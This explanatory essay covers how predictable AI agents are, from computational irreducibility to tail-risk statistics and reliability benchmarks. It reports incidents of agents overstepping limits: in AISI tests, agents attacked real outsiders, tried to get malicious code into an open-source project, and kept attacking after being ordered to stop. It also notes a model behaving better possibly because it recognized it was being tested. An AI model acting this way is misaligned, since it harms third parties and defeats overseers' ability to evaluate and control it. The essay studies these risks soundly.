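Rice's theorem concerns methods that must work for all programs, whereas the physicist Stephen Wolfram's concept of computational irreducibility applies to individual systems. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its behaviour without doing almost as much computing as the system does. Bedau's weak emergence rests on the same idea.

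The argument relies on Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can carry out computations as sophisticated as any other system's. If so, a person or computer trying to predict the system can't do more sophisticated computations than the system itself, and can't expect to find a shortcut. The principle is a hypothesis, and mathematicians have proved irreducibility, the lack of any such shortcut, for very few specific systems.

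Whether computational irreducibility applies to language models is uncertain. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), Wolfram argues that a single pass through a network is too shallow to be irreducible. Feeding the text back in to produce the next token might allow any computation, but he thought that ChatGPT mostly did shallow ones in practice. His view is less reassuring for today's agents, which reason at far greater length and can write and run their own programs.

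In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, published in July 2026, Wolfram shows that even a tiny program can pass many tests and still be wrong. He searched about four billion very simple machines that read and write binary digits, and found more than nine million that always add 1 to a number. Another gives the right answer for every number from 0 to 62, but turns 63 into 72. Wolfram also describes a program whose behaviour looks very complicated but which he could show to be correct for every input. He argues that every irreducible system has "pockets" of reducibility, features that people can predict without running the whole system.

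The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for these pockets systematically in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They studied the 256 possible rules for updating a row of cells, each 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. For each rule, they grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a new rule that would predict the blocks correctly. They succeeded for 240 of the rules.

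One of these, rule 146, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks follow a simple rule, under which any solid stretch of 1s shrinks steadily from both ends. An observer can therefore predict when a large solid stretch will disappear without predicting the fine pattern around it.

Physics also has systems that are easier to predict as a whole than in their parts. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly $10^{25}$ molecules in an office. Nobody can predict any one molecule's path beyond a few collisions, but a thermometer on the wall will show much the same temperature a minute later.

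However, the features that remain predictable may not be useful. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be proven irreducible. They found a simple prediction for it, that a particular pattern of five cells never appears after the start, but an observer can learn almost nothing else about the row from this. They also found no way to simplify the remaining 16 rules, though they could not say whether this was due to limited computing power.

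Being able to predict an agent's behaviour in aggregate helps to estimate its error rate but not its worst case, which is a single event. Similarly, we can predict a gas's temperature without being able to predict the path of any one molecule.

### Predicting a better player

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence. In Vinge's account, quoted by Arbital, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a character cleverer than the author would do.

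Yampolskiy gives a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any human. A person who could do so could also make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

Predicting an agent's decisions shows that a person is equally smart only if the person makes the predictions unaided and in time to use them. Someone who is bad at chess could predict a chess program's moves by running an identical copy. The proof also rules out only perfect prediction. A novice can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, and a player who could predict 95 of every 100 moves might still lose every game because of the other five.

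The proof also doesn't apply to agents that are less capable than the people watching them. The refund agent is no better than the staff at judging a cracked lid, but the staff still can't foresee its replies. Arbital's discussion of cognitive uncontainability, which Yampolskiy cites, allows for this, since a less competent system can still find options that people would not think to look for. Conversely, Arbital notes that in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where the best moves are well known, even a superintelligence could not play better.

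The usual reply to Vinge is that people can predict where a smarter agent will end up without predicting its steps. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the friend's turns, but he is confident they will reach the airport. One reader objected that this is unremarkable. A thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room at about 20°C, although nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

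Both examples depend on the observer knowing that the driver or thermostat has a particular goal and can achieve it. Bellot and colleagues found that this information is incomplete for an AI agent. The shop knows what it told its agent to do, but not for certain whether training gave the agent that aim or a similar one, such as leaving customers satisfied, which would have led to the same decisions in most of the record. If the two aims lead to different decisions under the new courier, a confident forecast of the outcome would be wrong for the same reason as a forecast of the action.

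Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance, and reviews several things that might stay predictable about a superintelligence. The physicist Michael Nielsen, for instance, suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. The shop can similarly rule out some outcomes without knowing anything about its agent's aims. If the bank allows no overdraft, the agent can't pay out more than the account holds.

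### People are unpredictable too

These limits apply to people too. A cashier who has never stolen from a till with a camera above it may be honest or may be waiting for the camera to break, and the record is consistent with both. Shops still hire cashiers and are mostly right to trust them.

One reason is that people are alike. As Bellot and colleagues note, people predict one another by attributing goals and beliefs, without knowing what goes on inside anyone's head. A manager can guess how a tired cashier will react to a rude customer because she has been tired and has met rude customers. In terms of the medical example, this shared nature rules out most of the strange world models that would also fit the record. Wolfram similarly describes human minds as close together in the space of all possible computing systems. An AI could be anywhere in that space, although one built to do human-like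 things would be nearer to us.

Language models learn from human writing, so a manager's intuitions about people often work for them too. The refund agent will probably respond to a broken wedding present much as a considerate person would. But these intuitions can fail without warning. A manager wouldn't usually expect a programmer who picks up careless habits to start praising Nazis, but some models trained to write insecure code did. An AI agent running a shop also claimed to have signed a contract at the Simpsons' house.

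A reference from a previous employer helps predict how a cashier will behave because it describes the same person the shop is hiring. An agent's record can be less useful in this respect, since its provider can replace the underlying model overnight. In other respects, the record can be much better than a cashier's and contain far more evidence than any reference letter. Unlike with a cashier, the shop can reset copies of its agent and repeat the same day's work a thousand times, or learn about one copy by watching ten thousand identical ones.

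The law also makes people more predictable, even in unforeseen situations. A manager who knows nothing else about a new cashier knows that the cashier could be fired, fined or jailed for stealing. An AI agent has no job, money or liberty to lose, so the threat of a penalty can only work through the people who build and use it. Yampolskiy quotes the lawyer Yavar Bathaee, who doubts that the law can properly encourage or deter particular effects of an algorithm if those effects are unpredictable, and warns that the algorithm's users may be unable to pay for the injuries it causes.

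## Rare behaviour: what small tests say about large deployments

A record of past behaviour can mislead even when the agent's work stays the same, because the record may be too short to contain a rare failure. Suppose the shop tests its refund agent before launch on 300 emails drawn at random from real requests, and the agent pays no forbidden refunds. The shop then gives the agent a million requests a year.

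### What 300 clean tests rule out

If the agent fails on a random request with probability $p$, the chance that it passes all of $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean result, statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the agent fails on less than about 1% of requests. For any large $n$ the limit is close to $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to near 1%, and a rate near 1% would mean about 10,000 forbidden refunds a year, or $400,000 at $40 each.

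| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a year at that rate | Chance that this many tests reveal a one-in-100,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 26% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 95% |

A failure that affects one request in 100,000 would happen about ten times a year, yet the shop's test had only a 0.3% chance of revealing it. A test with a 95% chance of revealing it would need as many requests as the shop gets in 110 days, and someone would have to check every result. Ten wrongful $40 refunds a year would hardly matter, but it would be unacceptable for the agent to email the whole customer list to a stranger even once.

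Companies that serve models to the public have the same problem on a larger scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output on each. It would produce one harmful output a day on average, but about 37% of days would pass without any, so the model could look safe even after a full day of real use.

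### Near misses

A tester who records only passes and failures throws away information. In the kettle example, the agent usually looked up the order first but had a 4.2% chance of paying immediately. Someone who ran it once would probably see the right behaviour and not learn that the agent sometimes paid first.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) bases its forecasts on each input's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model produces a given behaviour when it answers that input once. A tester can estimate this probability by running the model many times on the same input. If the behaviour is one fixed sentence, a single pass through the model is enough, because multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence.

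Suppose that $n$ inputs arrive in use, with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Jones and colleagues define two measures of risk:

$$\text{worst-query risk} = \max_i\, p_i \qquad\qquad \text{aggregate risk} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The worst-query risk is the chance that the most dangerous input produces the behaviour, and the aggregate risk is the chance that the behaviour happens at least once across all inputs. If each of a million emails has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a forbidden refund, the worst-query risk is only 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 99.995%. The shop could not prevent these refunds by looking for a dangerous email, because every email carries the same small risk. If a single email has a 50% chance and the others have none, both risks are 50%, and the shop could prevent the refund by finding that email.

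### Extending a straight line

To forecast the worst-query risk for a year, the shop needs to know about the riskiest email in a million, but it has tested perhaps 1,000. Jones and colleagues found that the riskiest inputs in a small test follow a pattern that often continues in a larger one. They first turn each elicitation probability into a score, which rises with $p$ and can be any number, positive or negative:

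$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of inputs with a score above $\psi$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$, which is negative, and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Only about one input in $n$ scores as high as the riskiest of $n$ inputs, so setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives a forecast of that input's score:

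$$\psi_n \approx -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

Every tenfold increase in the number of inputs therefore raises the top score by the same amount. For example, suppose ten of the shop's 1,000 test emails have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest has 1%. A line through these two points gives the following forecasts.

| Number of emails | Score of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
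|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.31 | 26% |

No test email had more than a 1% chance of producing a forbidden refund, but the worst email of the year is forecast to have about a 25% chance.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding a high level shrinks by the same factor with each equal step up, so the logarithm of that chance falls in a straight line. The theory doesn't establish which of the three patterns elicitation scores follow. Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect the Gumbel pattern, based on an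 analogy with how regularly a model's loss falls during training, and then check it against data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main check, they generated 100,000 requests for dangerous technical information on each of 19 topics. For each request, they measured the probability that a model would give a particular harmful answer. They tested two Claude models and the versions of these models before safety training. They then used small samples of the requests to forecast the highest probability in much larger samples.

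Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, the figure was 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as a success if the true risk were 0.1% or 10%. But the straight-line method was clearly better than a simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The baseline underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. The bell curve depends mostly on typical inputs, which reveal little about extreme ones. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

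The forecasts' average error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors made little practical difference, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. Still, a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which inputs were in the test, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the points follow a straight line.

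Jones and colleagues also forecast what share of requests would have an elicitation probability above a threshold such as 50%, in cases where a test of that size would probably contain no such requests. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about six, compared with more than 4,000 for the baseline.

Another of their experiments is closer to the shop's situation because no one was trying to misuse the model. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by five percentage points on average. The error was 14 points on questions where no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. A model's choice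 between two written options may also differ from what it does with real tools.

The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many inputs as the tests. That range would let the shop forecast a year's worth of emails from a test of 1,000, but a company that tests 1,000 queries and serves a billion would have to extrapolate a thousand times further.

### Sampling from a more dangerous version

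Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many different ways. When they sampled whole answers instead, they needed hundreds of runs per request, and their forecasts of the risk from the worst query were off by about 17 percentage points on average.

Angell and colleagues show how much a test with one answer per request can miss. They gave five safety-trained open-weight models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

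Another model judged which answers were harmful, so these counts depend on its accuracy. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful answer to 63% of requests. The figure for Olmo was only 17.9%, so the judge must have wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 of Olmo's harmless answers. But measuring a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 answers requires a judge that wrongly flags harmless answers even less often than that.

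To avoid drawing 10,000 samples per request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an established method for estimating the chances of rare events. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this altered version, and correct for the alteration. If $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the sampled answers, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

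Here $P$ is an answer's probability in the original model, $Q$ is its probability in the altered model, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the altered refund agent promises a forbidden refund in one reply out of ten, and each such reply is 10,000 times as likely as in the original. In 500 samples the shop would see about 50 of these promises and count each as 1/10,000, which gives an estimated rate of one in 100,000 replies. With the original agent, it would need 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one such promise.

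In tests by Angell and colleagues, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with ten to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, which don't require a harmful request. The method estimates the probability of any harmful answer rather than of one fixed sentence, and it needs little enough computation that developers could run it on a whole set of test questions. However, it requires access to the model's internal numbers, so the shop could not use it on a rented model. Angell and colleagues also tested only single answers from models that don't reason first, and they have only proposed an extension to longer exchanges. An agent's trajectory contains many outputs with tool results in between, which makes its probability harder to work out.

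Because these estimates took less computation, the researchers could measure the effect of rewording. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. One request, for help in spreading prejudice, had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 in its original wording, and a 19% chance in its most dangerous rewording. The shop would therefore learn little about how its agent handles complaints of cracked lids by testing it on a single email, however many times it repeated the test.

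Estimates from 30% of the rewritten requests predicted the worst-query risk in the other 70% well. This test was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves. The second group was only about twice as large as the first, and because the split was random, nearly every request in it also appeared in the first group in different words.

### When the inputs change

Everything so far, including the rule of three, assumes that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and do not study what happens when the distribution shifts.

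Suppose the shop has estimated that its agent will pay ten forbidden refunds in a year. Then someone finds a wording that wins a forbidden refund in 20% of attempts and posts it on a forum. If 1,000 people each send it once, the shop will pay about 200 forbidden refunds on these emails alone. The estimate was right for the old mix of emails, but the shop couldn't have predicted from a line through its old scores whether or when someone would publish a new wording.

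A fraudster can also choose which email to send and send it repeatedly. If an email has a 1% chance of getting a refund, sending it 100 times gives a 63% chance of at least one refund. Changes made without bad intent can have similar effects. For example, asking for answers in Python format brought out misaligned answers in the model that Dubiński and colleagues had trained partly on insecure code.

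Jones and colleagues suggest measuring elicitation probabilities both before and during deployment. The shop could take a fresh sample of emails each week, run a copy of the agent on them and fit the line again. It would then notice the forum's wording within about a week, though it would already have paid some refunds.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet in ten of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

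AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That leaves nine runs with unsanctioned actions for Mythos 5, a number that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
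| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |

The interval contains the true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If Mythos 5's true rate were 10%, nine or more such runs out of 43 would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 36%, nine or fewer would be just as unlikely. The other five models had 44 clean runs between them. Even if they all shared one rate, it could be as high as about 7% by the rule of three.

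These intervals allow only for chance variation between independent runs under fixed conditions, and AISI's runs were not independent. One agent left messages and materials in public, and later agents found and used them. The actual correlation between runs is unknown, but if it were 0.05, 43 runs would contain about as much information as 14 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 5% to 51%.

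Some of the tasks were also faulty. In a number of runs, the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution, so the agent had reason to think it could not succeed within the rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with such instructions. (These are not the same ten runs as those with actions against outsiders.) When a test mixes possible and apparently impossible tasks, the measured rate depends on how many of each the tester happened to include. The faults don't explain all the unsanctioned actions, because agents also took them in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

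Finally, AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and allowed internet access to measure the most the models could do. The public can't use the models in this form. Even AISI could not expect the same rate if it repeated the exercise. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by October AISI had restricted internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them.

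### One model, several rates

Later tests of Mythos 5 under other conditions found similar behaviour at very different rates. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated scenarios for AISI that resembled the incident but had no connection to the real internet. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of samples, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic restarted models from one point in the record of the most serious run. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

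The rates of 21%, 60% and 83% are compatible because they were measured from different starting points. The 21% rate comes from whole runs. The other two measure what the model does once it is in difficulty, since the simulated scenarios began with a summary of failed attempts and the replays began partway through a run that had already gone wrong. Forecasting a total from either of these two rates also requires knowing how often the difficulty arises. If the refund agent gave in to 83% of customers it had already refused five times, but only one customer in 10,000 persisted that long, the shop would pay 83 such refunds a year.

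A rate near zero can also have several explanations. GPT-5.5 never carried out an attack in the simulated scenarios, but its reasoning for holding back mostly mentioned practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task, so it might attack where the obstacles are smaller. Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos 5, attacked in only 0.3% of samples, but it also suspected far more often that its alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is due to better training and how much to recognizing the test.

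A model's answers to direct questions are no substitute for observing its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues added as many as 16 pieces of evidence to Mythos 5's summary of its work so far, indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, the model usually agreed that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they let it carry on with the task instead, it continued the attack in every sample. Even after they added an explicit order not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25 samples.

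When an event is this rare in ordinary work, it can be unclear which records to count when calculating its rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. It scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have had internet access and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in a set of records that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious, so the rate across that wider search was four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. This rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, largely because the wider search included so many records of other work. All four incidents came from tests built by one outside partner, in which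 a faulty set-up connected the models to the internet while their instructions described a simulation. The chance of another incident therefore depends more on how many other tests have the same fault than on either rate.

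## How predictable current agents are, as measured

Attacks on outsiders are so rare that an estimated rate may rest on a handful of cases. Ordinary failures, such as refunding the wrong amount, are common enough to measure by running each task a few times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured these failures this way in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Its approach comes from aviation, nuclear power and car-making, where engineers assess how often a system works, how consistently it behaves, how it performs under stress and how bad its failures can get.

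### Four dimensions of reliability

| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when the task is the same? | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Five rewordings of each task, tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it has probably failed? | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing |
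| Safety | How often and how badly does it break rules? | Another model reads the record of the run |

One of the two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24. A wrong answer key distorts the success rate and also makes an agent look overconfident when it solves a task and says so. On the 26 sound tasks, the agents' confidence matched their results noticeably better.

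To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take $p$, the share of the five runs at a task that succeeded, and give the task a score:

$$\text{score} = (2p-1)^2$$

Outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all the tasks.

An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1. Four successes score (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three score only 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because they are equally repeatable. An agent with a success rate of 80% could score 1, if it always solves the same four fifths of the tasks, or 0.36, if it solves every task four times out of five. Five runs give only a rough measure. An agent with an even chance on every task would average 0.2, because short series of coin tosses are often lopsided.

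The safety score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of a violation}$$

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a serious one 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, so that good averages elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. But the formula can hide one too. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that does something disastrous in 1% of them. A shop should look at the two factors separately.

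### Two years of newer models

The success rate rose steadily on both benchmarks over 24 months of model releases. Overall reliability, the average of the other three dimensions, improved only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks give agents more ways to go wrong.

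Outcome consistency was low for every model, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another try. In repeated runs, they chose similar kinds of action but in a different order. Their computing use also varied widely, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to budget.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a more capable model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more between runs. The consistency formula may also contribute, because a weak model that fails the same tasks every time gets a perfect score for them. Rabanser and colleagues note this effect on GAIA's hardest tasks, where some models became more consistent as they became less successful. Larger models still scored higher on overall reliability.

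Safety improved more clearly. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than their predecessors, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the same error the shop fears from its own agent.

These results come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and they might differ with other scaffolds. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which may make agents look steadier than they are in use. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran on their providers' defaults, and some of their variation may come from sampling. The newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors.

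### Faults and rewordings

Most models performed well when a tool timed out, returned an error or listed its data in a new order. Many did worse when a request was reworded. On GAIA, rewording caused pronounced drops in performance for several models, but on τ-bench it hardly affected most of the leading ones.

A change of wording can disrupt an agent more than a broken tool does. A tool that fails usually returns an error message, and the agent can try again, but nothing alerts an agent that it has misread a request. Rabanser and colleagues also point to the structure of the tasks. An airline agent that slightly misunderstands a customer still has only a few tools to choose from, while an agent searching the web may start in the wrong direction and base every later step on that mistake.

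The measure of robustness is a ratio:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{success rate after the change}}{\text{success rate before}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent that solves 80% of tasks in their original wording and 60% after rewording scores 0.75. Because this ratio compares totals, it can understate how sensitive the agent is to wording. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the agent still scores 1, although forecasts based on its original results would have been wrong for all 20 tasks. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and if it left out a detail that mattered, the resulting failure would count against the agent.

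The τ-bench result is the more relevant of the two for the refund agent, and the more encouraging. The shop can check it with a simple test: take 100 old emails, have someone rewrite each one in five ways, and count how many customers would have got a different decision. That count also includes the swaps that the ratio misses.

### Confidence that helps and confidence that doesn't

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. Discrimination is the chance that the agent gave a higher confidence rating to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

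Suppose three refund agents each handle 1,000 cases and get 700 right. The first always reports 70% confidence. The second reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. The third reports 99% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong.

| Confidence when right / wrong | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 70% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% / 30% | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
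| 99% / 90% | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The calibration column is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success, and the Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the actual 1 or 0. An agent that always says 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help staff choose which cases to check. If they have time for 300 cases, they have to pick at random and will find about 90 of the 300 errors. With either of the other agents, they can check the 300 cases with the lowest confidence and find every error.

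Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score for the predictability part of their overall score. In this example, the Brier score ranks the agent that says 99% or 90% last, although its stated confidence shows staff exactly which tasks to check. The shop can easily correct for this agent's overconfidence once it notices that the agent fails when it says 90%. No correction can help staff find the failures of an agent that says 70% every time.

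Agents have become better calibrated. Early models often reported high confidence on tasks they had failed, while recent ones, especially Claude models, report confidence much closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, however, discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, has not noticeably improved, and some of the newest models are worse at it than older ones.

Rabanser and colleagues report that discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench. But every model was severely overconfident, with only modest improvement in newer Claude models. For most models, setting aside the least confident answers raised the success rate no more than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. With just 26 tasks, a few cases can change such results, so the improvement on τ-bench is tentative.

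These agents also rated their work after finishing it. That is early enough for a written report, which someone can read before using, but a warning about a refund comes after the money has been sent, unless the scaffold holds the payment until the agent has given its rating.

### Can people tell where a model will fail?

If agents are poor judges of their own work, the people who use them might judge it better. Two studies from 2024 examined this, but both are now dated because they tested early models that answered single questions without tools.

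Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalize from what they have seen a model do. They asked participants how likely an unnamed model was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where a revision was likely.

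The conclusions people drew about language models' abilities followed a pattern that a small language model could learn, but the abilities themselves often didn't fit that pattern. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position a player held after a series of swaps in a football team. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem, but it got that one wrong.

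A more capable model can therefore perform worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Nobody would ask the first model to do basic calculus, but a user who has seen the second solve an advanced problem will probably trust it with basic calculus, which it will get wrong.

Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their results matched people's expectations, giving more weight to wrong answers for users who need more confidence before relying on a model. GPT-4 came first, with 0.569, for users who need only 50% confidence, and last, with 0.379, for users who need 99%. Its clear lead disappeared at the higher threshold, but its last place there means little, because the best model scored only 0.392 and the figures come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, with a model used in place of people.

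*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical text tasks. It scored each question from 0 to 100 by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it. Models got more answers wrong on questions with higher scores, so a person's sense of difficulty is a useful guide to where models fail.

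The models failed even some very easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Users therefore had almost no range of questions that they could trust a model to get right. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails on "Add 3913 and 92", then succeeds on "3913 + 92 =".

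Newer models also declined to answer much less often, and instead gave plausible wrong answers. People asked to check answers often accepted wrong ones, including on questions they recognized as hard. They missed few errors only on easy sums and many of the anagrams, where checking is simple.

A shop can measure how well its staff predict its agent without waiting for newer studies. Before opening a sample of finished cases, the staff could write down how likely the agent is to have handled each one correctly, then calculate the Brier score of their estimates. If that score is no better than they would get by writing down the agent's average success rate for every case, their intuitions about individual cases add nothing.

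### Forecasting from the task

A statistical model can replace intuition in predicting how well an agent will perform. In the self-driving example from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a simple curve predicts one car's performance well from how winding the road is. For the refund agent, the shop could record features of each email, such as the number of items in the order and whether the customer mentions an earlier refund, and fit a curve that estimates the probability of success from them.

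This forecast is available before the agent starts, unlike the agent's own rating. The paper describes a team that wants to use language models to clean data. The team could use a predictor to pick the cheapest model likely to succeed on each item and to hold back items on which every model would probably fail.

Features chosen for refund emails don't help with predictions about bookkeeping, so a predictor for new kinds of task needs more general features. In 2025, a group that included several of the same researchers rated test questions on 18 scales of demand, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge a question requires. They used these ratings to forecast whether a model would answer a question correctly. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, their forecasts were better than those of predictors that had learned from the text of the questions. Forecasting whether an answer will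 be correct is easier than forecasting a long run with tools.

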